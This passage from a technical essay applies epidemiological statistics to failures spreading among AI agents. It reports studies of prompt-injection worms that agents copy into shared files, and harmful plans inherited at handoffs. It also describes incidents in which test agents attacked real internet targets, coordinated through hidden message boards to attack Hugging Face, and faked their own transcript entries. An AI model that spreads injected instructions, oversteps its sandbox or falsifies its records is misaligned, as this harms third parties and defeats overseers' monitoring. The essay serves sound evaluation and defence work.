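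| Kimi-K2.6 | 78% | 44% | 76% | 0.84 | 2.12 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99% | 61% | 94% | 0.93 | 1.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 76% | 100% | 0.98 | 1.59 |

The models differ less in how often exposed assistants adopt the goal than in what happens afterwards. Even GPT-5.6 Luna adopted it in 69% of exposures. The goal spread less with GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6 largely because compromised assistants running these models copied it into a new file about half as often as those running the other two. Clean assistants therefore seldom came across a file containing it. A test that showed each agent a poisoned file and recorded only adoption would have missed this difference.

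The results also depend on what counts as a compromise. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98% of assistants ended up with the attacker's goal in memory, but only 71% also kept enough of the copying instruction to spread it. The 71% figure is more suitable for estimating R, and the 98% figure for counting harm.

The simulations also cut off many chains before they had finished spreading. Of 69 DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs, 65 ended with no clean assistants left or within three time steps of the chain's deepest hop, so it is unknown how much further those chains would have gone. The researchers corrected for this with a method from survival analysis, which uses each interrupted chain only up to the point of interruption. The corrected estimate is that 85% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro chains would still be spreading at hop 7. GPT-5.6 Luna's chains mostly stopped spreading well before the runs ended, and the share still spreading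 halved about every two hops.

To estimate R, the researchers built three larger worlds, each with 30 assistants, three poisoned files and up to 60 time steps, and ran each model once in each world. They traced compromises back to the last suspect file the assistant had read, though some had no identifiable source. Assistants compromised in the first 15 steps went on to compromise between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, depending on the model. For those compromised in the next 15 steps, the average was below 1 because fewer clean assistants remained. The early figures rest on only 19 to 30 compromises per model, so one assistant can change them a lot. Kimi-K2.6 has the highest R because a single assistant compromised 19 others. The remaining 24 averaged about 1.4.

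In a rough check against these worlds, the final-size equation predicts outbreaks that are too small. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, R = 1.59 predicts that 64% of assistants end up compromised, or about 71% after allowing for three seeds in a group of 30. In the simulations, the attack reached 90–100% of assistants with this model and with GPT-OSS-120B. One likely reason is that the early R is too low, because the number of clean assistants in a group of 30 falls noticeably within 15 steps. Another is that the contacts were far from random. The researchers arranged the files so that two to six independent ones could reach every assistant, and so that outbreaks would neither die out nor saturate trivially. An R above 1 in these worlds is therefore partly a result of how they were built.

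### Uneven spread and speed

In the larger worlds, 53% of compromised assistants compromised no others, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of all transmissions. Epidemiologists describe such unevenness with a dispersion parameter, k. If the number of transmissions per compromised agent follows the usual negative binomial distribution with mean R, its variance is R + R²/k. For R = 1.6, the variance is close to 1.6 when k is very large and rises to 8 when k is 0.4.

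The researchers estimated k at 0.37 for Kimi-K2.6, 0.62 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 1.18 for GPT-OSS-120B. Estimates for SARS and COVID-19 lie roughly between 0.1 and 0.6. GPT-5.6 Luna showed no excess variation, and none of its assistants compromised more than three others. In the simple model behind the final-size equation, a small k makes a given seed less likely to take off but does not change the size of a successful outbreak.

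Because some models spread failures much more than others, it matters where a safeguard is placed. If an operator could have silenced the top 20% of spreaders, R for all models together would have fallen from 1.66 to roughly 0.5. Silencing a random 20% would have left it at about 1.3. The 0.5 figure is a best case, since the top spreaders are known only afterwards. However, each of the three largest spreaders was the most widely read assistant in its run, and an operator can count readers in advance.

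R also does not measure how fast an outbreak spreads. That depends on the generation interval as well, the time between an agent's own compromise and those it causes. The median in the larger worlds was 10 time steps for most models, but this mainly reflects how often the schedule gave each assistant a turn, so it cannot be converted into hours. The interval determines whether people have time to step in. An outbreak with R = 6 passes a thousand new compromises in its fourth generation, and one with R = 3 in its seventh. If a generation takes ten minutes, the difference is half an hour. If it takes a week because colleagues reuse each other's reports only now and then, the difference is three weeks. A safeguard that barely changes the final size can therefore still be worth having if somebody uses the extra time.

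### One contact at a time: RogueHandoff-20

Wu and colleagues measured only adoption. In the 20 scenarios with inherited work that make up their benchmark, RogueHandoff-20, the harm rate was 40–95%, compared with 0–5% on normal tasks. They also gave each model the same harmful goal as a direct request to find out how much the inherited work contributed. The harm rate was 5 to 45 percentage points higher after the handoff. DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried out the harmful action in 40% of scenarios when asked directly and in 85% when it inherited the work, so a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests can badly understate how readily it adopts harmful goals from another agent.

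How much of the harmful trajectory is handed over also matters. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no harm when it received only the first quarter, half or three quarters, but it never completed the task safely either and often ran out of time. When it received the whole trajectory, which ended in a fully specified action, the harm rate rose to 85%.

Wu and colleagues inserted the trajectories themselves, and no agent found another agent or passed anything on, so these results don't show an outbreak. If every adopter passed the plan on, a 40% adoption rate would give R = 0.8 with two contacts and R = 2 with five. The experiment didn't measure the number of contacts, so Wu and colleagues treat R as something to estimate in each deployment.

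### A projected R of 21 to 32

The largest published values of R come from *AgentWorm*, and they are projections. In 2,250 trials across five models, a compromised agent tried to get another agent to install an instruction, run it and pass it on. All three steps succeeded in 40% to 84% of trials, depending on the model. The researchers then assumed that each agent meets five peers per cycle of interaction, which gives 2.0 to 4.2 new compromises per cycle. They also assumed that operators clean up 5% of compromised agents per cycle, so that a compromise lasts about 20 cycles. On those assumptions R lies between 21 and 32. (The paper uses the label R₀ for the 2.0 to 4.2 as well, although that figure covers one cycle rather than the whole time an agent stays compromised.)

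The result is very sensitive to the assumed inputs. The researchers also considered a scenario in which operators clean up half of the compromised agents each cycle, and their formula gives an R between 1.6 and 2.4. If each compromised agent contacts one peer per cycle instead of five, the formula gives 0.7 at the average success rate of 63%. The trials measured success per target but not contacts or recovery, and with success fixed at 63%, changing the assumptions about those two alone moves R from 0.7 to about 28.

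The measured success rate can understate spread because a trial counted as a success only if the target also ran the harmful command, which spreading does not require. Agents on Kimi-K2.5 passed the instruction on in 55% of trials but met all three conditions for success in only 40%, so the projection is too low for that model in this respect.

The attacking agent could also try up to three times. For DeepSeek-V3.2, success rose from 54% on the first attempt to 78% within three. Retries weaken a safeguard, and a single-message test can't reveal this. If a safeguard halves the chance that each attempt succeeds, from 50% to 25%, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds falls by only a third, from 88% to 58%.

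### Harm amplification

Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026), in *HARP*, measure spread by harm amplification rather than R. They built a financial assistant from seven specialist agents and ran each request twice from the same starting state, once cleanly and once under attack. They scored how far each agent's output departed from the clean run, averaging a rule-based score and two scores from AI models. Harm amplification is the total departure across all agents divided by the departure of the attacked agents alone.

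With one attacked specialist and no defence, the ratio averaged 3.91, so each unit of departure in that agent came with almost three more in other agents. The ratio averaged 1.47 to 1.64 when several agents colluded, shared corrupted context or carried delayed triggers. These lower ratios don't mean the attacks were milder, because the more agents an attack targets, the more of the total counts as local. If an attack targets every agent, the ratio is 1 by definition.

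Each request passes through a fixed workflow once, so the ratio has no threshold like R's. It can also fall without any benefit, so an evaluator learns more from its numerator and denominator. In one scenario, a guard that checks each specialist's work brought the ratio down from 3.44 to 1.52, but the total departure (the numerator) stayed at 0.55 while the attacked agent's own departure (the denominator) rose from 0.16 to 0.36. That rise may be partly because the score counts a blocked output as a departure. The guard did cut successful attacks, from 44% to 6%.

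### How far the comparison with disease holds

Injected instructions can change at every hop, whereas a virus usually mutates slowly enough for epidemiologists to treat its transmissibility as constant over a short outbreak. In *AgentWorm*, the success rate per hop was 86–96% when agents passed on a link or a software package, and 74% when the model had to rewrite the instruction. *Share-Borne AI Virus* also tested an attack without the attacker's server, on the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Compromised assistants left the instruction out of 32% of the files they wrote at the first hop and about 65% at the next two. For attacks of this kind, an R measured at the first hop is too high for the rest of the chain.

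Attackers can also improve an instruction before they release it. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, finding a text that spread among GPT-OSS-120B assistants took 109 trial runs and less than $2 of model use. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the search took 4,002 runs and about $199, and for much of it hardly any chain reached a second hop. Stopping early would have led to the conclusion that the attack doesn't spread on that model. A model's R therefore depends on how much effort the attacker puts in.

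Unlike contacts between people, contacts between agents are designed. In a pipeline where each agent hands its work to exactly one other, R cannot exceed 1 however susceptible the agents are, and the length of the pipeline caps the outbreak, so the final-size equation is of little use. Operators can also remove a contact permanently by changing a setting, which public health officials can rarely do.

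Recovery is a bigger problem for the equation, because a cleaned agent may be as susceptible as before. If so, an outbreak with R above 1 may never end. In the simplest model without immunity, it settles with a share 1 − 1/R of agents compromised at any one time. For R = 3, that means 67% of agents are compromised at any given time, indefinitely, whereas in the model with immunity 94% are compromised once each. Both models have the same threshold at R = 1, so the threshold is a safer guide than either model's prediction of size.

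Files make reinfection likely because they outlast the compromise of the agent that wrote them. In one of the larger simulated worlds, a single file directly compromised 14 assistants over 41 time steps. In another, an assistant read a planted file and resisted it, but three other assistants read the same file later. Those three and the assistants downstream of them accounted for 25 of the 28 compromises in that run. Resetting a compromised agent therefore reduces R only by preventing the agent's own further contacts, since other agents can still read the files it wrote.

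R also depends on the deployment as much as on the model. With GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6, the share of compromised assistants ranged from none to all across simulated worlds with the same level of activity. Summary measures such as group size or the number of sharing partners did not predict this share across models. The share depended on which files the first compromised assistant touched and who read them. A single published R for a model and a safeguard therefore reflects the contacts in the test system. If developers published the chance of adoption and retransmission per contact, along with the number of contacts in the test, operators could substitute their own number of contacts.

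## How many independent observations does a test contain?

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents shared one message board. After a few of them found a way in, hundreds of others dropped what they were doing to join. If those few had failed, most of the rest would probably never have attacked. The 700 agents therefore provide little more evidence about whether a safeguard prevents such attacks than a single attack would.

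Standard formulas for uncertainty assume that observations are independent. Agents in the same outbreak provide largely the same information, so an evaluator who counts each agent as a separate observation will be far too confident in the result.

### How much information a group carries

Statisticians measure this overlap with the intracluster correlation, ρ, which is the correlation between the outcomes of two agents in the same cluster. If ρ is 0, knowing one agent's outcome doesn't help predict another's in its cluster, while if ρ is 1, all agents in a cluster have the same outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome in large clusters, ρ is roughly the variance of the compromise rate across clusters divided by p(1 − p), where p is the overall share of agents compromised.

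Failures that spread tend to produce high values of ρ. Suppose half of all runs stay clean, and in the other half an outbreak compromises 64% of agents, which is the final size for R = 1.6. Then p is 0.32, the compromised fraction in every run is 0.32 above or below p, and ρ = 0.32² / (0.32 × 0.68) = 0.47.

The loss of information follows from the variance of a sum, which adds up all the individual variances and all the covariances between pairs. In a cluster of m agents, each with variance σ², there are m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of size ρσ². The total is mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ], whereas m independent agents would give mσ². The ratio of the two is the design effect:

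Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of agents divided by the design effect. For 100 systems of 50 agents each, with ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7. The 5,000 agents therefore provide as much information as about 318 independent ones, and the correct confidence interval is about four times as wide as one that assumes all 5,000 are independent.

Increasing the number of agents in each of the 100 systems from 50 to 1,000 raises the effective sample size only from 318 to 333, and adding more agents can never raise it above 100/0.3. Doubling the number of systems to 200, with 50 agents each, raises it to 637. An evaluator with a fixed budget should usually test more systems and keep them small, as long as they are large enough for a failure to spread realistically.

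The formula assumes that clusters are of equal size and that each whole system either has the safeguard or lacks it. It also requires a value for ρ, which an evaluator can estimate only with data from several clusters.

### Sixty incidents against twenty

Counts of incidents can mislead in the same way. Suppose an evaluator records 60 incidents in ten runs of a test system without a filter and 20 in ten runs with it. The usual comparison treats these counts as Poisson, meaning that incidents occur independently at a steady rate. Under that assumption, if the filter did nothing, each of the 80 incidents would be equally likely to occur with or without it. A split at least as uneven as 60 to 20 would then occur less than once in 100,000 tries, so the filter looks clearly effective.

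The counts for each run tell a different story:

| | Incidents in each run | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 50, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 60 |
| With the filter | 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 20 |

One outbreak supplied 50 of the 60 incidents, and the remaining runs without the filter averaged slightly fewer incidents than the runs with it. A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, but the runs without the filter have a mean of 6 and a variance of 239. Statisticians call this excess variance overdispersion.

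It would be wrong to drop the outbreak as an outlier, because the filter may prevent large outbreaks. If the other incidents are unrelated, counting the outbreak as one event leaves 11 events against 20, with a p-value of 0.15. That comparison tests whether the filter prevents seeds, but not whether it limits their growth. One large outbreak in ten runs against none in ten is very weak evidence about growth.

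The negative binomial model, used earlier for transmissions per agent, allows for the extra variance by giving each run its own underlying incident rate. A small dispersion parameter k means very uneven counts. The estimate of k from the runs without the filter is about 0.15. In the Poisson analysis, the incident rate without the filter is 3 times the rate with it, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 5.0. If k is 0.15 in both groups, the interval widens to between 0.3 and 30, so the data are compatible with a filter that prevents 97% of incidents and with one that triples them. Even this interval is unreliable, because the estimate of k depends almost entirely on one run.

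Cluster-robust standard errors require fewer assumptions. The evaluator keeps the data at the level of agents but adds up the prediction errors within each cluster before calculating the variance, so agents within a cluster can be correlated in any pattern. The method needs many clusters. With fewer than about 40, the standard errors tend to be too small, especially when one cluster is much larger than the others.

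A permutation test works with fewer runs. The evaluator repeatedly reshuffles the labels "with" and "without" among the 20 runs and checks how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. In this example, the group that receives the run with 50 incidents almost always ends up with at least 60 in total, so more than 99.9% of the reshuffles match or exceed the observed difference of 40. The p-value is therefore above 0.999, whereas the earlier analysis of the same data gave one below 0.00001.

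With few runs, a permutation test cannot produce a small p-value, however well the safeguard works. Three runs in each group can be labelled in only 20 ways, and two of these are the most extreme split and its mirror image, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. The minimum falls to 0.03 with four runs in each group and 0.008 with five.

### What conversation does to identical agents

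*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tested whether copies of one model still count as separate observations after they have talked to each other. Each run had eight copies of Qwen3-122B, identical except for a private briefing document. The copies spent 30 rounds discussing how to divide a budget. Before and after the discussion, they answered a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets.

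Copies that talked after receiving the briefings changed their answers more than copies that received the briefings but did not talk. The extra change, summed over five personality traits, was 0.92 points in one budget scenario and 0.91 in another, or about 0.18 points per trait. The comparison had eight runs with conversation and five without, so there are 1,287 ways to assign the labels. In the first scenario, all eight runs with conversation showed more change than any of the five without, which gives a p-value of 1 in 1,287, or about 0.0008.

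Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting population is one replicate. This seems right, but their headline result, a shift in the average, doesn't establish that agents are correlated, because eight agents could all drift without influencing one another. In a further control, each agent wrote privately, with no partner but the same number of model calls, and about three quarters of the shift still appeared. The remaining difference between talking and writing alone could be due to chance (p = 0.14 and 0.39). Much of the drift may therefore come from long contexts, whether or not agents interact.

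A better reason to count runs is that agents in one run share a history. The choice of unit made a large difference in one of the study's comparisons, between agents with briefings and conversation and agents with neither. There, p was 0.002 when the analysis counted agents and 0.0545 when it counted runs. Zheng and colleagues also repeated part of the experiment without the software that extracts memories from conversations, using three runs on each side. The difference in one scenario was 1.71 points, but p was 0.10, the lowest value a permutation test can give with so few runs, and they label the result exploratory.

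### Why quiet tests prove little

Many seeded failures, such as a poisoned document planted in the system, die out even without a safeguard. Tests of protected systems often end with no outbreak, and evaluators then credit the safeguard for a result that might have happened without it.

Let q be the chance that a single seed's chain dies out. This happens only if every chain started by the agents it compromises dies out too. Averaging over a negative binomial number of transmissions gives

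q = [1 + R(1 − q)/k]^(−k)

With R = 2 and a dispersion k of 0.2, the solution is q ≈ 0.81. About 62% of seeds compromise no other agent, and another 19% start a chain that soon ends. If an evaluator plants one seed in each of five systems with no safeguard, the chance that none of them has a large outbreak is about 0.81⁵, or roughly a third.

How unevenly agents transmit matters as much as R. If transmissions were scattered at random among compromised agents, with R still at 2, only 20% of seeds would die out, and all five tests would stay quiet about once in 3,000 tries. A k of 0.2 is fairly extreme. The lowest value estimated in the *Share-Borne AI Virus* simulations was 0.37. At that value, 70% of seeds die out and all five tests stay quiet 17% of the time, which is still too often for five quiet tests to count as evidence.

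An evaluator therefore needs to run the same seeded test without the safeguard and see how often an outbreak occurs. With R = 2 and k = 0.2, 14 single-seed tests are needed before a series with no outbreaks would be surprising at the usual 5% level. Planting five seeds in each run lowers the chance of no outbreak from 81% to about a third. However, the test then represents a heavier attack, and the five seeds in one system still count as one run.

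A series of tests without an outbreak puts an upper limit on the risk. If each of n independent systems has an outbreak with probability p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This result is known as the rule of three, and it means that after n independent trials without an event, the 95% upper limit on the risk per trial is about 3/n.

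Here n has to be the number of systems. If 100 systems of 50 agents produce no compromises, the upper limit is 3% per system. Dividing by 5,000 agents instead gives 0.06%, which would be right only if the agents were independent. The evaluator can't justify the smaller figure by estimating ρ from these data, because data with no compromises contain no variation.

The approximation is poor for small n, so the exact formula is better. If none of five systems has an outbreak, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 45% on the probability of an outbreak. With R = 2 and k = 0.2, an unprotected system has an outbreak 19% of the time, so five tests without an outbreak can't rule out that the safeguard does nothing.

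The unit counted as an observation also has to match the claim. A hundred independent systems that all face the same attack text can support a claim about that text, but they count as only one observation for a claim about attacks in general. Microsoft's April fix for Copilot showed that success against one wording can be weak evidence of protection against others.

### When two runs are really separate

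All this assumes that runs are independent of one another, even if the agents within them are not. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) describes two conditions that an evaluator has to establish first. Giving a run a final label such as "success" or "failure" requires outcome finality, meaning that no later event can change the result. Counting runs as separate trials requires cross-unit separation, meaning that no run can change another's relevant conditions or outcome. Either condition can hold without the other. For example, waiting for a delayed operation to finish settles one run's result but may leave a changed file for the next run, while giving each run its own storage protects the next run but does not settle an operation that is still pending.

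They demonstrated both problems by replaying fixed tool calls, without a language model. In each of 200 pairs, run A asked a service to write a value, and the service applied the write after a delay of 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. Run B then began a fresh task using the same service. A's write changed B's score in all 150 pairs with a delay, but in none of the 50 without one, because B's own set-up overwrote A's value. The write affected 0 of 200 pairs when the two runs stored their values separately, and also 0 of 200 when the evaluator waited for A's write to finish, reset the service and checked the reset before starting B.

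The timing of the score mattered just as much. Scoring when the agent stopped recorded 50 successful writes out of 200, while waiting for each write to finish recorded all 200. Casheekar and Tangirala chose the delays and the shared service, so these counts don't estimate how often such problems occur in real evaluations. The replay shows that a fresh task is not enough to separate two runs, and that a pending write can undo a reset.

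Both problems can affect a seeded test of a safeguard. If a run ends while a poisoned file is still unread in a shared folder, the evaluator can't conclude that the seed died out. The evaluator should let the run continue until nothing in it can spread further, or record the result as unresolved. If the next run can open the same folder, the two runs belong in the same group. Grouping connected runs corrects the number of independent observations (from 400 rows to 200 pairs in the replay), but it doesn't remove the influence between them, so what A did still affects B's score.

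Readers of published results often can't check whether test runs were independent. Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed ten public evaluation protocols and found explicit statements about resets or deliberately retained state more often than statements about unfinished operations or evidence that runs were separate. The technical fixes can be simple. In the container test by Wu and colleagues, switching off networking in the receiving container blocked the unwanted read without stopping the agent's local work. Harbor, another evaluation tool, creates a separate network for each project by default, and a direct read from one container to another failed in that setup.

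### Nineteen actions in ten runs

In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that its test runs had not stayed separate. Agents had to break into a simulated network and find a protected piece of data. They had open internet access, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how some agents took their search onto the real internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer refused the code.

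The report gives these counts, from which the nine runs for Mythos 5 and the row for other models follow by subtraction:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

To test whether Mythos 5 misbehaves more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, it is more reasonable to count runs than individual actions. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. A Poisson comparison of 17 actions with 2, allowing for the number of runs, gives a p-value below 0.005, but it treats the actions as independent. AISI states that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent.

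Even that is too confident, because the runs were connected. One agent left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a company blog post summarising the institute's technical report, adds that a Mythos 5 agent exposed an access token, which works like a password for its GitHub account. Agents in other runs took over the account and used a shared code repository as a message board.

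One of those agents was running GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Chaos Labs, it used the inherited account, signed up with outside network services and ran a malicious server from its test machine. This was presumably the single Sol run in the table. Sol might have had no such run without the influence of an earlier one, in which case the true difference between the models is larger than the table suggests. But some of the nine Mythos runs may also have acted as they did because of an earlier run, which would make the difference smaller. We can't tell from the counts which effect is greater.

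The behaviour may also have had a common cause across runs. An error in the task instructions led agents in some runs to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI thinks this contributed, although some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. Willison calls it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber filters attacked real targets. Those settings may explain why the behaviour was possible, but they can't explain why it appeared in only some of the runs that shared them.

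The count shows that agents can behave this way under these conditions without anyone asking them to, although one run would have been enough to show that. It also correctly describes this batch, in which 8% of runs contained unsanctioned actions. It does not give a rate for future tests. The standard interval around 8% is about 4% to 15%, but it assumes 122 independent runs, and the ten runs with unsanctioned actions could represent anywhere from one to nearly ten independent starts. AISI likewise says that it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

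The quiet runs are also easy to over-interpret, because the five other models had only about nine runs each. By the exact form of the rule of three, nine quiet runs are consistent with a true rate of up to 28% per run, which is higher than the 21% observed for Mythos 5.

### Seven hundred agents and one attack

The Hugging Face intrusion also began in an evaluation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to exploit a given software weakness. The agents ran in separate sandboxes but installed software through the same internal package store, and some worked out how to leave messages there. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. METR reports that the agents that looked for a way to cheat, and so came across one another, had usually been given one of these tasks.

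The share of agents that joined the attack depends heavily on the denominator. The 700 attackers were 58% of the about 1,200 agents that used the message board between 8 and 13 July. Some of the 1,200 had probably finished before the attack began, so 58% may understate how readily agents joined. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90% quickly took part. Among all the agents OpenAI launched, the share was at most a few per cent.

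The 90% figure comes closest to a probability of adoption after exposure, but it applies to a selected group, since agents already trying to cheat were probably more willing to join in. The analysis covers only agents that used the board, so it has no comparison group of similar agents that never saw it. To learn how an ordinary agent would respond to such a board, an evaluator would have to show it to randomly chosen agents.

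An ordinary margin of error would not be valid for any of these percentages, because all 700 attackers were on one board and joined one attack. If ρ were as low as 0.3, the 1,200 agents would provide only about as much information as three independent agents. ρ may well be higher, given how quickly hundreds of agents changed course together, but it can't be estimated from a single board.

Repeated outbreaks would be more informative than more agents on the same board. Anderson reports that OpenAI had cleared an earlier message board without noticing it, and that the agents eventually set one up again. METR notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised boards during training since May. If the models learned during training to look for boards, the later board was partly a product of the earlier ones, so it is not an independent second observation.

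The investigation is far more useful for learning how the behaviour spread. Over 50 agents found the board within hours of the first message. One agent became a coordinator, and of 30 agents METR sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. On 11 July, one agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems, another reproduced it and posted the method, and hundreds switched to the attack. These observations suggest where a safeguard might stop the spread, for example by blocking messages through the package store, but one incident can't show how well it would work.

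The records were also vulnerable to failures that spread between agents. Agents on the board developed a way to fake entries in their own transcripts, so that a transcript showed one command while the agent ran another, and the method spread through the board. METR found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts. These were small tests, and METR warns that its search, which relied heavily on AI models, probably missed some. A recording error that spreads between agents can distort many observations in the same direction, and collecting more transcripts from the same board will not average it out.

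## Why can a randomised comparison of agents still give the wrong answer?

A comparison is biased if its average result over endless repetitions would still differ from the quantity the evaluator wants to measure. More independent runs make the estimate more precise but don't remove this bias, so an evaluator who runs a biased comparison many times ends up confident in a wrong answer.

*Randomization for the susceptibility effect of an infectious disease intervention* (Eck, Morozova and Crawford, 2018) revisits the conditions that Greenwood and Yule set out in 1915 for a valid vaccine comparison. Vaccinated and unvaccinated people must be alike and equally exposed to the disease, and the diagnosis must not depend on who had the vaccine. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, but it can't keep their exposure equal afterwards, because the vaccine changes who becomes infectious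 and so who exposes whom.

### Dilution

When only some agents in a group have a safeguard, the others benefit from their neighbours' safeguards. Comparing the two sets of agents therefore understates what full adoption would achieve, a problem called dilution.

Take a large group in which R is 2 and any agent is equally likely to meet any other. A filter cuts the chance of adoption at each contact by 60%. If z is the share of all agents that end up compromised, the final-size equation splits into 1 − exp(−Rz) for agents without the filter and 1 − exp(−0.4Rz) for agents with it. Solving the two together gives:

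| Coverage | Compromised without the filter | Compromised with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| A handful of agents | 80% | 47% |
| Half | 59% | 30% |
| All | – | About 5 agents per seed |

Giving every agent the filter lowers R to 0.8, and outbreaks die out. But an evaluator who gives it to a random half of the agents will conclude that it halves the risk, and may predict that full adoption would still leave 30% of agents compromised. Giving the filter to only a few agents doesn't correct this error. The comparison agents then show the true risk without filters, but a few filters barely lower R, so the filtered agents still face a full outbreak.

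Investigators can look for dilution by checking whether unprotected individuals do better when more of their neighbours are protected. *Herd protection of unvaccinated adults by oral cholera vaccines in rural Bangladesh* does this by relating each unvaccinated adult's risk of cholera to vaccine coverage in the surrounding area. An evaluator could similarly check whether unfiltered agents fail less often when more of their contacts have filters. A clear trend would reveal dilution, but predicting the result of full adoption would still require extrapolating beyond the coverage tested.

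### A helpful safeguard that looks harmful

Under some designs, the comparison can even point in the wrong direction.

Suppose agents work in pairs, and the evaluator gives a safeguard to one randomly chosen agent in each pair. An agent's chance of being compromised from outside is 19% with the safeguard and 20% without it. A compromised agent passes the failure to its partner half the time if it lacks the safeguard, and never if it has it.

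The agent with the safeguard has a 19% risk of being compromised from outside. If it avoids that, it can still catch the failure from its partner, so its total risk is 0.19 + 0.81 × 0.20 × 0.5 = 27.1%. Its partner faces only the outside risk of 20%, because nothing spreads from an agent with the safeguard.

| Pair | Risk with the safeguard | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| One agent has the safeguard | 27.1% | 20% |
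| Neither has it | – | 28% |
| Both have it | 19% | – |

The safeguard appears to raise risk by 7.1 percentage points, but it lowers the outside risk of the agent that has it, and giving it to both agents cuts their risk from 28% to 19%. The comparison fails because every agent with the safeguard has a partner that can spread failures, while every agent without it has a partner that can't. More data makes the wrong answer look more certain. The 7.1-point gap is about one and a half standard errors with 100 pairs, which a careful evaluator would call inconclusive, but more than six with 2,000 pairs.

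A somewhat better safeguard would also look harmful in mixed pairs. If it still blocked all onward spread, it would have to cut the outside risk from 20% to about 11% to look harmless.

Morozova, Cohen and Crawford (2017), in *Risk ratios for contagious outcomes*, worked out when such reversals happen in pairs with exactly one treated member. In their model, an individual's risk at any moment is its susceptibility multiplied by its current exposure, from outside and from an infected partner. The comparison has the right sign if the treatment doesn't affect onward spread, but it can have the wrong sign if the treatment reduces onward spread much more than susceptibility and spread within the pair is strong enough relative to the outside source. For example, when the risk from a compromised, untreated partner is ten times the outside risk, a treatment that cuts susceptibility by 10% will eventually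 look harmful if it cuts onward spread by more than 19%. At the same ratio, a treatment that cuts susceptibility by half will look harmful only if it cuts onward spread by more than 75%.

The answer depends on when the evaluator stops the test. Suppose each agent faces an outside risk of 1% per hour, and a compromised partner without the safeguard adds 10% per hour. The safeguard makes an agent 10% less susceptible and stops it from compromising its partner. By the formulas in Morozova and colleagues' supplement, the safeguard appears to reduce risk by about 6% after one hour, but during the third hour it starts to appear to increase risk. After a day, 30% of agents with the safeguard are compromised, compared with 21% of their partners without it.

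### How the method of randomising affects the sign

Eck and colleagues extended the analysis to groups of any size and compared three ways of randomising. They first considered a treatment that only reduces onward spread and does not change the recipient's own susceptibility. Quarantine after infection is close to this, as is a rule that holds back a compromised agent's messages. An accurate measure of the recipient's own protection should be zero. The table gives their results for groups of n agents.

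| Method | Safeguarded neighbours of an agent with the safeguard | Safeguarded neighbours of an agent without it | How the safeguard appears to affect its carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate coin flip for each agent | Same on average | Same on average | No effect |
| A fixed number m in every group | m − 1 | m | Harmful |
| All or none of each group | n − 1 | 0 | Protective |

When a fixed number of agents get the safeguard, the problem comes entirely from a difference of one neighbour. An agent can't be its own neighbour, so agents with the safeguard have one fewer protected neighbour than agents without it. That difference matters a lot in a pair but little in a group of 50, where the two counts might be 24 and 25. The comparison is therefore riskier for small teams of agents.

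A treatment may change both an agent's susceptibility to failure and its chance of spreading failure to others. Eck and colleagues found in simulations that treating a fixed number of agents per group can then reverse the sign of the estimated effect on susceptibility if both effects go in the same direction and the effect on spread is larger. Randomising whole groups can reverse the sign if the effects go in opposite directions. For example, suppose agents work in pairs, and a rule blocks all spread between them but raises each agent's risk of failure from outside the pair from 20% to 21%. Each agent's total risk is 21% in pairs with the rule and 28% in pairs without it, where failures can still spread. A company could rely on this result when deciding whether to adopt the rule everywhere, but it would be wrong to conclude that the rule makes a single agent more resistant.

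Assigning the safeguard by coin flip avoids the reversal in both analyses, as long as the chance of getting the safeguard is the same in every group. In the pairs above, an agent with the safeguard has a safeguarded partner half the time, so its average risk is (19% + 27.1%)/2 = 23.05%. The average for an agent without it is (20% + 28%)/2 = 24%, so the comparison correctly favours the safeguard. But an evaluator who then analyses the data as matched pairs will use only the pairs in which one agent has the safeguard and the other doesn't, and will again find a risk of 27.1% with the safeguard and 20% without it.

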